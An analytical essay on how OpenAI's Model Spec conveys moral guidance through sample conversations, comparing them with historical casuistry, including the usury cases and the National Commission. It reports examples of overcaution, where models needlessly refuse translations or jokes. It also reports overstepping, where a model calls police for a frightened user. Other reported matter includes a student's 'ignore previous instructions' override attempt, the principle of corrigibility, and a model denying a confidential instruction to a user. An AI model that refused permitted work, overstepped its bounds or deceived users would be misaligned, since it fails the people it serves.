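# Worked examples in OpenAI's Model Spec as a casuistic method of moral specification

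## The Model Spec and its example responses

The Model Spec (the Spec) is a public document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its AI models to behave. OpenAI published the first edition on 8 May 2024 and has revised it seven times since. Most of the text consists of principles in ordinary prose, on topics from bomb-making and suicide to flattery. Short sample conversations appear among the principles. A typical one gives a user's request and then two answers, one labeled "Compliant" and the other "Violation".

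In casuistry, a long tradition of moral reasoning, people settle a new case by comparing it with cases whose verdict is already clear. Moral particularists go further and doubt that good judgment depends on general principles at all. Someone who learns about the Model Spec through its sample responses could easily think it works this way, conveying morality mainly through examples of good and bad answers. Whether it does depends on what else the document contains and on what OpenAI uses the samples for.

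### Purpose and readers

OpenAI's post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (25 March 2026) gives the fullest account of the document's purpose. OpenAI writes that the Spec is primarily for human readers, namely its employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers, who need a shared text to understand and debate. Because the intended behavior is public, people can distinguish it from bugs. Dozens of employees have contributed wording, and anyone at the company can propose a change.

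In the 27 October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) describes only the overview as mainly for people and calls everything after it direct instructions to the model, with commentary set apart in boxes. People can still read and dispute those instructions. OpenAI trains its models toward the Spec but calls it "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the wanted behavior and leaves out the training recipe. A printed example is therefore first of all something for a person to read. How much a model learns from such examples is a separate question that would have to be tested by experiment.

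OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe how its models should behave at some point between the present and three months ahead, and it acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully match the text.

OpenAI also separates its own goals from the model's. Benefiting humanity is a goal for the company, which does not want a model to pursue it on its own initiative. OpenAI wants the model to follow a ranked set of instructions, even when some people would dislike the result in a particular case. It reasons that training a model to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society would make OpenAI the judge of morality on a very broad scale.

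### Authority levels, firm rules and defaults

Every principle in the Spec and every instruction a model receives has an authority level, which determines who, if anyone, can override it. OpenAI calls this ranking the chain of command. The October 2025 and October 2026 editions have the same five levels.

| Level | Who gives instructions at this level | What can override them | A principle at this level in October 2025 |
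|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation | No detailed steps for making weapons |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec, its policies or a message it adds to the conversation | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages | No erotica or extreme gore outside contexts such as science, history or art |
| Developer | Customers who build products on OpenAI's models; the Spec adds some defaults | Higher levels; a developer can explicitly change the defaults | Information, without definitive advice, on legal, medical and financial matters |
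| User | People who use those products; the Spec adds some defaults | Higher levels; a user or developer can explicitly change the defaults | Do not lie |
| Guideline | OpenAI, through the Spec | Any higher instruction, or just a cue from context | Do not avoid a topic merely because it is controversial |

To apply the ranking, the model collects every instruction that might bear on the request and gives each one the level of its source. It then discards any instruction that conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher one, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that looks like a mistake. The remaining instructions govern the answer. Web pages, quoted passages and the output of software tools have no authority unless a user or developer gives them some. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

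One of the Spec's examples applies this procedure to a math tutor that a developer has instructed to give hints and never the full solution. A ninth-grade student tells the tutor to ignore its previous instructions and solve the problem. The student's message comes later but ranks below the developer's instructions, so the compliant tutor offers to work through the problem together and asks for a first step.

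The ranking also limits moral argument. A user might warn that thousands of people will die unless the model sets a rule aside. Under the October 2025 text, such a plea must not change how the model interprets a higher-level principle.

OpenAI divides the Spec's instructions into firm rules and defaults. The firm rules are set at the root or system level and are mostly prohibitions, and neither users nor developers can override them. Defaults apply unless a user or developer asks for something else. Only an explicit instruction can override user-level defaults, such as truthfulness. Guidelines, the lowest level, can also be overridden implicitly. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as it can at this level to avoid being paternalistic. It acknowledges that a model could in theory derive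 some of the defaults from broader principles, but considers this impractical during a conversation and less predictable for the people using the model.

The Model Spec thus gives a good deal of moral guidance in plain prose, which readers can understand without sample conversations. Root principles forbid help with violence and sexual content involving minors. A user-level default covers how the model answers moral questions. When asked whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally set out laws, norms and differing cultural views without taking a side. But if asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, it should state clearly that these are wrong.

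Where such prose leaves a gray area, OpenAI supplies two kinds of "interpretive aids", decision rubrics and concrete examples. A decision rubric lists considerations to weigh. Under the rubric for side effects, such as deleted files or money spent, the model should minimize irreversible actions, stay in proportion to the task, avoid bad surprises and prefer steps that someone can undo, while still finishing the job quickly and well. This classification makes the examples aids to the principles. In the same post, however, OpenAI compares the Spec with a written constitution and the case law around it, which would give the examples more weight.

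### The editions and the five values

The February 2025 edition made the rules part of the ranking of instructions, whereas the first edition had placed them above and outside it. OpenAI also gave up its copyright in the 2025 text, so anyone may reuse or adapt it, and began publishing the source files on GitHub.

Later changes were mostly additions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 edition renamed the top level from "Platform" to "Root", placed it above "System", and added principles for models that take actions in the world. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance on users who show signs of delusion or mania and a section on protecting people's relationships with others. Both came with new examples, including some on loneliness and relationship advice, so OpenAI was writing principles and examples together at that point. In December it added a section for users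 aged 13 to 17. The edition of 18 August 2026 clarified how a model should handle false premises and dropped some advice that only older models had needed.

The edition of 29 October 2026 has a new skeleton. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the guidance under five values, with the aim that models should judge well in situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes what the company means by each:

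- **Faithfulness to human intent**: understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. OpenAI calls this the foundation, and the chain of command is now a part of it.
- **Harm minimization**: keeping to firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.
- **Honesty and transparency**: being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain.
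- **Human agency**: strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
- **Care**: attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on.

*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, compares the revision with the August text in detail. The five values replace the old main headings, which included "Stay in bounds", "Seek the truth together" and "Use appropriate style", and the principles for teenagers move under harm minimization. OpenAI adds that the model should respect other human values too. The five are a way to organize two tensions, between the individual's interest and society's, and between the immediate instruction and longer-term goals.

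Some of the substance changed too. A new root principle requires the model to remain "corrigible", which means it must cooperate when people with the proper authority want to monitor, correct, replace or stop it, even when it is confident that they are wrong. The principle on side effects dropped from root to user level. Most of the detailed style guidance is gone, as are the sections "Love humanity" and "Be warm". "GPT" has replaced "the assistant" as the name for the model throughout.

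The new headings name values, but the units beneath them are the same as before, each with a principle, its authority level and, often, some examples. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged and the document as a whole similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice, still made of principles and rules of action. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, likewise reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

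### The form of an example pair

The best-known example is probably the one OpenAI chose for its March 2026 post. A user writes, "Help me write a business plan to start a tobacco company." In the compliant response, the model says the industry is competitive and heavily regulated, then continues, "Here's a structured business plan to guide you". The Spec omits the plan itself, as it usually does with long answers. In the bad response, the model calls the venture "a complex endeavor that requires addressing ethical concerns before creating a competitive business model" and offers a list of ethical questions. The violation label below it, a short phrase that names the fault, reads "Emphasizes needing to ethically justify starting a tobacco company".

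A standard example pair consists of a prompt, a compliant response, a violation and sometimes a label. In the October 2025 edition, this one also has a title, "Providing helpful context without imposing a subjective moral judgment", and appears under the principle "Assume best intentions". Under that principle, the model should read requests charitably, encourage intellectual freedom, and never refuse unless the chain of command requires it. The principle is at root level, but its wording makes the charitable assumptions only defaults, which give way to instructions from higher up.

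The two answers differ in several ways. One gives a plan and mentions regulation, while the other gives no plan and mentions ethics. From the two texts alone, a reader could conclude that the model must never raise ethics with an entrepreneur. The label identifies a narrower problem, the suggestion that the user owes the model a justification before getting help.

Many examples depart from the standard form. Some have only a compliant response, such as the one in which a user asks whether US rules on dangerous pathogens cover the Ebola virus and the model says yes. A question about affirmative action has two compliant answers. In one, the model disclaims any opinion and offers to present several perspectives, and in the other it sketches both sides straight away. Labels sometimes praise a good answer, and a few examples include a middle grade, "Minor issues". When a user writes "I want to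 shoot someone", the compliant response addresses the person's feelings and suggests talking to somebody, a bare refusal counts as a minor issue, and asking whether the user already has a gun is a violation. Many labels give no reason of their own. For example, "Conflicts with The chain of command", which recurs through the document, only refers the reader back to the principles.

OpenAI kept this form of example when it reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026. 日本時事新聞 describes one from the new edition in which a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants to order a lava cake. Placing the order at once is a violation because it ignores the earlier request, and refusing outright is a violation because it gives that request too much weight. In the compliant response, the model asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like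 to wait a little before deciding. Because the example shows errors in both directions, it narrows down the right answer more than a single bad response could.

### What OpenAI wants from an example

OpenAI set out its criteria for the examples in the March 2026 post. There should be only a few, chosen for being the most informative. They usually pair a compliant response with a non-compliant one, "often on a hard prompt near an important decision boundary". They should make a difficult conflict explicit and show a clear position on it. They should leave out unrelated ambiguity and complexity, so they are not meant to simulate realistic conversations. As a secondary goal, they should model the tone and style OpenAI wants, which are hard to convey by description.

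The October 2025 edition has more than ninety examples, which is a lot to read from start to finish but very few compared with the variety of things people ask ChatGPT. OpenAI leaves the wider range of unusual requests to its evaluation suites, which are separate sets of test prompts.

The tobacco example meets the other criteria fairly well. It involves a real conflict between respect for a lawful project and concern about a product that kills its customers. The prompt is a single sentence that doesn't indicate who the user is, where they live or whom they hope to sell to.

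A better example of the tone criterion is the user who asks how to replicate a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The compliant and violating responses open with the same refusal, word for word. The violating response ends there, while in the compliant one the model also offers to help the user appeal the insurer's decision or find a patient advocate. Both refuse the same request, so they differ only in how the model declines. It is hard to say how much weight this criterion still has, since OpenAI retired most of its style guidance seven months after publishing it.

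Not every example is near a boundary. One user in the October 2025 edition asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and the compliant answer is an immediate yes. The question is morally trivial, so the example makes sense only as a correction to models' tendency to call everything complex and retreat into many perspectives. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that many of the new examples in the October 2026 edition have "overdetermined answers", in which every relevant consideration already supports the same answer, so a model or a reader doesn't learn from them what to do in a difficult case. If that is right, OpenAI has not met its own standard, which is demanding because an example on a hard prompt has to clarify something that the principle above it leaves open.

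## What the examples add to the written principles

One way to test whether the Model Spec teaches morality mainly by example is to remove the examples and see how much guidance is left. Some examples add little to the principles, others settle questions the principles leave open, and at least one seems to go against the principles. What an example adds depends on which of four main roles it plays.

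### Four jobs an example can do

Many examples only illustrate a principle whose application was already clear. In the 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user asks the model to score a proof of the Pythagorean theorem by a student named Mike, and the model gives it 5 out of 5. The user then submits the same proof under the name Maria. The *Model Spec* marks a second score of 5 as compliant and 4.5 as a violation. The principle above this example already requires the model to ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards in similar situations, so a reader could have predicted the result.

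An example can also narrow a principle that is too vague to apply. OpenAI concedes in its March 2026 post that "Be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), by the philosopher Henry Richardson, gives an influential account of this kind of narrowing. Richardson proposed that people can make a norm more specific until it fits the case. He offered this as an alternative to two common accounts of moral decisions. Deducing the answer from a general norm fails when norms conflict or have exceptions, and weighing conflicting norms by intuition leaves little to say about why one outweighed another. The more specific norm has to stay within the scope of the old one and add a relevant clause about, for instance, when, why, by what means or toward whom a person should act. Richardson considers the revision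 justified if the new norm coheres better with everything else the person accepts on reflection.

Two neighboring examples in the Spec add a clause about why the user is asking to the general rule against facilitating illicit behavior. In one, a user wants help building a spherical bomb and asks for its volume in order to buy enough explosives. In the other, a user just asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter. The arithmetic is the same, but the model must refuse the first user, who has stated a plan to build the bomb, and give the second, who has only mentioned one, the answer with a short safety note.

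Specification in Richardson's sense doesn't need examples, though, and OpenAI does much of it in prose. Its rule on hazardous information allows a general overview of methamphetamine and its dangers but no quantities, temperatures or durations. In the bomb case, too, OpenAI already states in the surrounding text that the model should refuse when a user indicates illicit intent, even if it would give the same information in another context.

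When two principles conflict, an example can show which takes priority, though here too OpenAI sometimes states the ranking outright. For conflicts between honesty and confidentiality, it ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission and the disclosure of confidential information. In one example, the model moves down most of this list. OpenAI has told it, in strict confidence, never to use the word "delve", and a user keeps probing for the instruction. The model first refuses, then feigns ignorance, and finally answers "NO" when the user asks whether it has seen the text recently. A reader could have worked out from the list that this answer would be marked as compliant, though it is surprising in a section called "Do not lie".

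Some examples concern the manner of an answer. When a user asks for racist jokes, the model refuses in both responses. The compliant response offers other jokes, while the violation opens with "I can't in good conscience condone racism", which OpenAI labels judgmental and preachy. Such examples can carry moral guidance even when they don't affect whether the model helps or what it tells the user. OpenAI seems to have treated manner as etiquette, with little to do with morality, when it retired the section "Love humanity" as style guidance. Mowshowitz's objection that loving humanity isn't a style is reasonable, since people do judge one another morally for how they speak to someone in trouble.

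### What remains when an example is removed

The deletion test consists of removing an example, including its title, responses and any labels, and checking whether a careful reader could still tell from the remaining prose what answer OpenAI wants. OpenAI sets nearly the same standard for its rules, in that a reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognizes as following or breaking the rule. If the prose met this standard everywhere, the examples would add only guidance on the manner of answering. The test depends on judgment, so someone who reads the principles differently may get different results.

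In one example, a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person if that could stop a nuclear war, and demands a one-word answer. The compliant response is "Yes". The violations are "No" and a reply that calls the question complex. Without the example, a reader would have to decide whether to apply the usual neutrality on moral questions or the instruction to answer plainly where there is "no moral ambiguity". The prose doesn't settle this, but nearly every reader would judge that one person's hurt is small beside a nuclear war. So the example illustrates a rule with a case whose answer is overdetermined, a fault that *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* finds in many of the Spec's examples. Like the question about tall people, it is still useful as a warning against needless hedging.

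Honesty and kindness conflict more directly when a user writes, "I cheated on my girlfriend. Do you think she'll ever forgive me?" In the response marked as a violation, the model replies that it is sure she will if the user is truly sorry, which is labeled as a decision to lie to reduce the user's anxiety. The written text would still rank honesty above kindness without this example. The sentence just above it rules out even white lies meant to make someone feel better, and "Do not lie" is a user-level principle, while "Be warm" was only a guideline. OpenAI's March 2026 post cites this conflict as one that the written text addresses.

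Without the example, the reader would lose the compliant response, in which the model sympathizes, admits that it can't predict what the girlfriend will do, and offers to talk about rebuilding trust. A reader who had only the prohibition on white lies might have written something honest and cold. The example is there to show a manner of answering. Its title, "A white lie that's over the line", is slightly confusing because it suggests that some white lies are permitted, which contradicts the prose.

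Another user asks, "do you think it's bad that i use fentanyl 2x a week?" Both responses warn of overdose and addiction. In the violation, the model also apologizes and says it "cannot in good conscience endorse or encourage" the drug, although the user hasn't asked for an endorsement. In the compliant response, it explains why even small amounts are dangerous and suggests a doctor or a local support group. Like the tobacco business plan, this example is about helping without moralizing, but the user has much more at stake. The principle above it requires the model to raise concerns briefly and respectfully, for the user's benefit, and not to be argumentative. A reader could work out the content of the answer from that principle and the rules on health advice. The two responses add an illustration of what "respectfully" means here, a word that people interpret quite differently.

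The written principles leave more undecided in a pair of examples about roommate ads. Both users ask for an ad seeking "someone fun and active" in Brooklyn, but one adds "No white people" and the other adds "No parents". The model should write the first ad without the racial exclusion and explain that the exclusion would be discriminatory. It should write the second ad as requested, and the Spec treats refusing as a violation.

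The example about race appears under the rule against hateful content, which covers slurs, insults and language that demeans or dehumanizes people. A preference about roommates isn't obviously any of these, so a reader could have thought the rule didn't apply. The example extends the rule to exclusion, and the example about parents shows where that extension stops. Without the second example, a cautious reader might have refused both exclusions, because OpenAI's list of protected groups ends in "etc." and the US Fair Housing Act protects families with children as well as racial groups. Neither violation has a label, so readers have to work out for themselves why parents are different. Still, the two examples together do what Richardson described and make a vague norm more specific, by showing whom it protects, which the prose alone would not have done.

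In one example, a user asks, "Is the tooth fairy real?" In the response marked as a violation, the model answers no and explains that the tooth fairy is a mythical figure. In the compliant response, it answers that some people believe and some don't, and that what matters is the special feeling of finding a surprise in the morning. Without this example, someone working from the written principles would probably have given the first answer, because the Spec calls for evidence-based information on factual questions. The honesty principle also forbids deliberately withholding anything that would materially change the user's understanding, and only an explicit instruction can override it.

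The compliant response has some support in the text. The example appears under a root-level principle about the letter and spirit of instructions, under which the model should consider context and the plausible goals of everyone involved, including third parties. The violation label mentions a child listening along with a parent, but the prompt doesn't. OpenAI could defend the response as literally true, since some people believe in the tooth fairy, but it is the sort of evasion that the honesty principle was meant to exclude. In the example, tact toward a possible child takes priority over a straight answer. No written principle includes that ranking, and the ban on white lies makes it harder to guess.

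In the last case, a user who is sick of their job plans to quit the next day and wants help with a resignation letter. In the violation, the model writes a professional letter. In the compliant response, it recalls that the user has been saving for a home and needs a stable income, and says it wants to pause before drafting anything. Under the principle at issue, "Highlight possible misalignments", the model should simply help in most situations. If a request may conflict with the user's long-term goals, it should briefly note the discrepancy and then respect the user's decision. A natural way to follow this would be to write the letter and add a sentence about the down payment, but the example requires the model to put the long-term goal ahead of the request, at least until the user replies. The compliant response would seem rather paternalistic beside OpenAI's other advice on respecting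 users' choices.

OpenAI has since addressed some of this in prose. The October 2026 text quoted by Mowshowitz uses the example of an angry email that the sender might regret. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. According to Newsroom America, a new subsection also explains how the model should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want. The new edition therefore gives written guidance on a conflict that the 2025 edition resolved largely through the letter.

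The written principles alone lead to the right kind of answer in three of the six cases, those of the nuclear war, the unfaithful boyfriend and the fentanyl. They don't, or don't reliably, for the roommate ads, the tooth fairy and the resignation letter. These cases were picked for the moral questions they raise, so the even split doesn't show how often the principles would be enough across the whole document.

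The test also slightly overstates how much the prose conveys without examples, because some of what remains after deletion consists of examples too. OpenAI often puts short sample questions inside its principles. The questions about genocide and slavery, for example, clarify much of what OpenAI means by "fundamental human rights violations". The rule on political manipulation includes three sample requests, among them one for a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. These samples look like ordinary text and have no compliant response or violation, but a reader learns from them in much the same way as from an example pair.

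### How many examples there are, and what they judge

Counting the examples gives a rougher but broader picture. The figures below cover the parts of the October 2025 edition that bear most on morality. Each titled example is counted once, however many turns its conversation has. An example is a pair if it has at least one response marked compliant and at least one marked as a violation. A pair is labeled if at least one of its violations has a phrase to explain what is wrong.

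| Part of the Spec | Examples | Pairs | Pairs with a violation label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume best intentions | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Stay in bounds | 58 | 50 | 27 |
| Don't have an agenda | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Do not lie, and Don't be sycophantic | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Highlight possible misalignments | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Love humanity | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 96 | 78 | 46 |

The choice of parts is debatable. "Stay in bounds" includes some examples with little moral content, such as how to greet the user of a code-checking tool, while the examples about the tooth fairy and racist jokes fall outside all six rows. The same counting rule gives about 180 examples for the whole edition, so slightly more than half are in these parts.

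That substantial number shows that OpenAI relies on examples throughout its moral guidance, but their distribution is evidence against the idea that they provide most of that guidance. About 60% are in "Stay in bounds", where the written rules are also the most detailed and often include their own exceptions and borderline cases. If OpenAI were using examples in place of principles, one would expect to find them where the principles are least detailed. "Love humanity" is a very vague principle, but it has only five examples, and only two of those are pairs.

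The labels matter because a reader who knows why a response is wrong can apply the reason to other cases. In 32 of the 78 pairs there is no label, and the reader has to infer the fault by comparing the responses. In another seven, the only label is "Conflicts with The chain of command". In all seven, the model declines a request it should have fulfilled, such as giving out the mayor's office number or writing a critique of OpenAI, so the label effectively means that the model had no authority to refuse. The other 39 pairs, half of the total, have labels that give a reason of their own. Many of those reasons are short, such as "Overstepping", which is the full label on a response in which the model calls the police for a frightened user.

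Nearly all of the examples are about how an assistant should answer rather than what a person should do. In more than twenty of the 78 pairs, the violation is a needless refusal, as when the model won't translate a question about cannabis into German or roast a balding professor who has asked for it. A person who studied these pairs would learn when an AI model should help people, but not much about how people themselves should live.

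The model gives its own verdict on whether something a person does or feels is all right in only about half a dozen of the 96 examples. Besides the misgendering case, users ask fairly easy moral questions: whether tall people may play sports, whether to be nice to a friend, and whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day, read erotica with one's wife, or have romantic feelings for the model. The model approves every time, though it attaches a condition to the romantic feelings.

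On harder questions, the examples favor responses that don't take a side. When a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the compliant response gives the advantages of each. In the violation, the assistant argues for adoption, citing the number of shelter animals that face euthanasia and the conduct of puppy mills. OpenAI objects that the "overly moralistic tone" might put off people who have good reasons to go to a breeder. The example leaves open the moral question of whether those reasons outweigh the animals' interests. OpenAI explains that an assistant is there to assist humanity, not to shape it, and acknowledges that this kind of neutrality may be controversial.

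The morality in the examples is mostly that of a role, like the professional ethics of a librarian or a pharmacist. OpenAI itself compares the model to a conscientious employee who may push back politely but leaves the final decision to the user.

### How far the claim holds

The October 2025 edition of the Spec conveys moral guidance mainly through its prose rather than its examples. A reader could learn from the prose alone what the model must never do, whose instructions prevail, when it should keep its opinions to itself and that it may not tell a comforting lie. The examples are 96 short conversations, many without a stated reason, and a reader who had only those could easily infer the wrong rules. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models adhere to their developers' published specifications, rightly treats the examples as secondary, introducing the Spec as a set of detailed behavioral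 guidelines that also includes examples.

Some of the examples are more than "interpretive aids." An aid to interpretation shouldn't change the answer a reader would get from the principles, and the tooth fairy example probably does. The roommate ads and resignation letter examples settle points on which reasonable readers of the principles could disagree. In such places OpenAI is specifying morality by example, and anyone who skipped the examples would misunderstand what it wants.

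Examples may also matter more in writing the Spec than the finished text suggests. OpenAI writes that good ones are "often central" to developing an update. Employees may argue over a particular conversation, agree on the right response, and only then write the principle. If so, some of the written principles began as judgments about cases, even though the published document puts the principle first.

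The examples probably provide a smaller share of the guidance in the October 2026 edition, at least on style, because many of the 2025 examples illustrated style rules, most of which OpenAI has since dropped. OpenAI's new emphasis on values and good judgment also relies more on general principles. The remaining examples would then matter mainly for narrowing those principles and ranking them when they conflict, so they need to cover cases the written principles don't already settle.

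## Casuistry as Jonsen and Toulmin describe it

Casuists have for centuries used cases to settle points that principles leave open, as OpenAI does with its roommate ads. The best-known modern account of their method is *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), by Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist who trained as a Jesuit, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The title alludes to the word's bad reputation. *The New Casuistry* (Tremblay, 1999), an article that recommends the method to lawyers, quotes a 1945 encyclopedia that gives "quibbling, rationalization, sophistry" as one meaning of the word.

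Jonsen and Toulmin wanted to recover an older meaning of casuistry. It was at its height between 1556 and 1656, when Catholic priests who heard confessions had to decide how serious a sin was and what penance it deserved. Richard Miller, a scholar of religious ethics, distinguishes between using such reasoning when a person doubts whether a rule applies and using it when two clear rules apply but the person can keep only one.

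### The steps of the method

A casuist starts from a paradigm case, whose verdict is so clear that hardly anyone needs an argument for it. In a passage quoted by Spohn (1993) in *The Magisterium and Morality*, Jonsen and Toulmin write that even a small child "knows at a glance" what is wrong in a typical case of cruelty or unfairness. In their view, people judge such cases first, and moral principles get their support from those judgments. Tremblay defends this order by arguing that if a sophisticated moral theory turned out to justify slavery, we would give up the theory and keep our opinion of slavery. The argument works well for slavery but less well for the cases on which people want advice, because few of us have judgments about those cases that are firm enough to overturn a theory.

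The casuist then arranges other cases around the paradigm by analogy, from the most similar to the least, and looks for where the new case fits. Often it lies between two paradigms. Tremblay imagines a lawyer, Mark, who is sure that he must never lie to a welfare official to obtain undeserved benefits. Mark is equally sure that he must never refuse to make a direct legal argument for a client who has hired him to protect her rights. He finds his actual problem hard because it resembles both cases.

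A paradigm case usually comes with a maxim, a short saying that gives the reason for the verdict. "One may repel force with force," an old maxim about self-defense, clearly covers someone who fights off a robber in the street. It is less convincing if the defender provoked the attack or could easily have walked away. Maxims hold only for the most part, so a casuist who cites one still has to ask whether the present case is typical.

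Casuists went through a traditional list of circumstances: who, what, when, where, why, how and by what means. The Philosophers' Magazine reprints a case from Elizabethan Catholic literature about whether innkeepers sin by serving drunken men. Its answer is that innkeepers who provide a house for evil pastimes sin mortally, because they invite the wickedness and help it along, but that innkeepers may under certain conditions serve drunken men even strong drink. Casuists similarly asked whether fear for one's life, reputation or property could justify a lie, and considered how serious, imminent and certain the harm was.

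The casuist also indicates how much confidence the opinion deserves. Jonsen and Toulmin follow Aristotle in contrasting geometry, whose conclusions are necessary, with practical matters, where conclusions are presumptive and new facts can overturn them. Casuists therefore aim at what Tremblay calls "probable certitude". In the sixteenth century, a "probable" opinion was one supported by good reasons or respected authors, even if its opposite was more likely to be true. The Dominican theologian Bartolomé de Medina argued in 1577 that a person may act on a probable opinion even when the opposite is more probable. This doctrine, called probabilism, later badly damaged casuistry's reputation.

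Finally, the casuist gathers the arguments and reaches a resolution. Jonsen and Toulmin think that moral considerations support a verdict side by side, "like strands to a rope or roots to a tree" (quoted in Tallmon 2001, *Casuistry*), whereas one false step ruins a chain of deductions. A doctor who decides to tell a patient bad news might cite the patient's right to know, the plans that depend on knowing and the trust that a lie would destroy. If someone refuted one of these reasons, the other two would still count. However, arguments that share a mistaken assumption all fail together, so adding more of them doesn't strengthen the case.

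The resolution is advice about what this person should do now. Jonsen says moral philosophers often examine the reasoning and leave the answer to their audience. A casuist also leaves the decision to the person, but offers an answer that others have found reasonable in a similar case.

### How the verdict on usury changed

Jonsen and Toulmin work through three historical series of cases, on usury, equivocation and killing to avenge an insult. In the review *Principles, First or Last?*, Gaffney considers these the book's best historical sections. The usury series shows especially well how a verdict can change as circumstances accumulate.

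In the paradigm case, someone lends money to a poor neighbor and demands more in return. Noonan (1966), in *Authority, Usury and Contraception*, describes how strong the scriptural case against this seemed. One psalm includes not lending at usury among the marks of a just person. In the Latin text of Luke's Gospel, Jesus tells lenders to hope for nothing from a loan, which theologians took to rule out any profit. They also argued that a borrower uses up money, as one uses up bread or wine, and owes back an equal amount, so a lender who asks for more is charging for something that doesn't exist. The maxim was therefore that a lender may take nothing beyond the sum lent.

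Now suppose that the borrower repays six months late and the lender therefore has to pay a penalty on a debt of his own. Theologians allowed him to claim the penalty from the borrower on a ground they called *damnum emergens*, or loss that arises. The maxim still stands because the extra money makes up for a harm and is not a price for the loan.

Suppose next that the lender is a merchant who would otherwise have put the money into trade. He loses profit for as long as the borrower has the money. This ground for charging interest, called *lucrum cessans* or profit that ceases, was more controversial. Thomas Aquinas rejected it because a lender can't sell a profit that he doesn't yet have and might never get. Later theologians increasingly accepted it as commerce grew and a merchant with cash could nearly always find a use for it. In the resulting doctrine, as *Usury Redux* (Burke, 2020) summarizes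 it, usury is taking interest without a just title, and both kinds of loss can provide one.

In a further case, the merchant makes no loan. He puts 1,000 florins into a trading partnership and expects a profit of about 120 florins a year, which was acceptable because he shares the risk. He then gives up 40 florins of the expected profit to insure his capital, and insurance was acceptable too. Finally, he sells the remaining 80 florins of uncertain profit for a guaranteed 50, which is an ordinary sale. He is now guaranteed his 1,000 florins back, plus five percent a year.

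*In Defense of Commercial Capitalism* (Decock, 2012) describes this "triple contract" as a sophisticated technique for getting around the ban on usury, and examines how the theologian Leonard Lessius of Antwerp (1554–1623) treated it. Pope Sixtus V condemned partnerships with guaranteed capital in 1586, and the Jesuits disagreed among themselves about the triple contract into the eighteenth century. According to Burke, confessors changed their practice between 1822 and 1836, when Rome told them not to trouble penitents who took moderate interest within the law.

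The casuists kept the maxim throughout this series, but they kept finding charges that it didn't cover. This looks like moral progress if a rule made to protect poor neighbors shouldn't prevent a merchant from financing a ship. It also looks like a series of small permissions that eventually allowed, under another name, what the paradigm forbade. The merchant with a triple contract has almost the same financial position as the usurer. The best reason to treat them differently is that the merchant's partner is a trader who expects to gain from the money, whereas the usurer's borrower is in need. None of the three contracts depends on that difference, so the casuists may well have reached the right verdict for reasons that left out the most important consideration.

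### The National Commission

Jonsen and Toulmin became interested in casuistry through their work with the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. The US Congress created the commission in 1974 to recommend conditions for publicly funded research on people, including vulnerable groups such as children and prisoners. Jonsen was one of its eleven members, and Toulmin worked with it for several years. Toulmin described the experience in "The Tyranny of Principles" (1981) and *Equity and Principles* (1982).

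Five of the members were scientists, and the others included lawyers and theologians. According to Toulmin, they never split between scientists and non-scientists, and they came close to agreement on almost everything, including quite detailed recommendations. Many observers had expected endless quarrels, and one had joked about "matters of eternal principle decided by a six to five vote". The members came this close to agreement as long as they proceeded "taxonomically", taking one difficult class of cases at a time and comparing it with clearer and easier ones. One hard question Toulmin gives as an example is whether researchers may inject a few five-year-olds with an experimental vaccine that could benefit countless other children.

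The members began to disagree when they explained their reasons. The Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. They knew what they agreed on, Toulmin writes, but "could not agree why they agreed". He inferred that they were surer of their particular judgments than of the principles that supposedly justified them. In his view, members cited principles mainly to connect the group's conclusions with their own wider beliefs.

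The Commission's official work fits this account less well. Tom Beauchamp (1994), a leading defender of principles in bioethics, points out that Congress had told the Commission to explore "basic ethical principles". The Commission settled on three and tied each to an area of research practice: respect for persons to informed consent, beneficence to the assessment of risks and benefits, and justice to the selection of subjects. *Public Moral Discourse*, a chapter published by the National Academies, treats the principles in the Commission's *Belmont Report* (1978) as the basis of its recommendations, which reverses Toulmin's order.

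The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because a Catholic and a humanist can both accept respect for persons even though only the Catholic believes that God created people in his image. Toulmin's story is good evidence that a group can agree on practical questions without agreeing on the foundations of ethics. It is much weaker evidence that a group can do without mid-level principles such as respect for persons, since the members evidently shared such principles and may have relied on them when they compared cases.

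The story is also one participant's recollection, and there was no second commission that started from principles to compare it with. Agreement among eleven appointees who had worked together for years does not prove that their answers were right, but it does make plausible Toulmin's practical advice that people who disagree about theory should try comparing cases before they give up on agreeing.

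### Jonsen's version for the clinic

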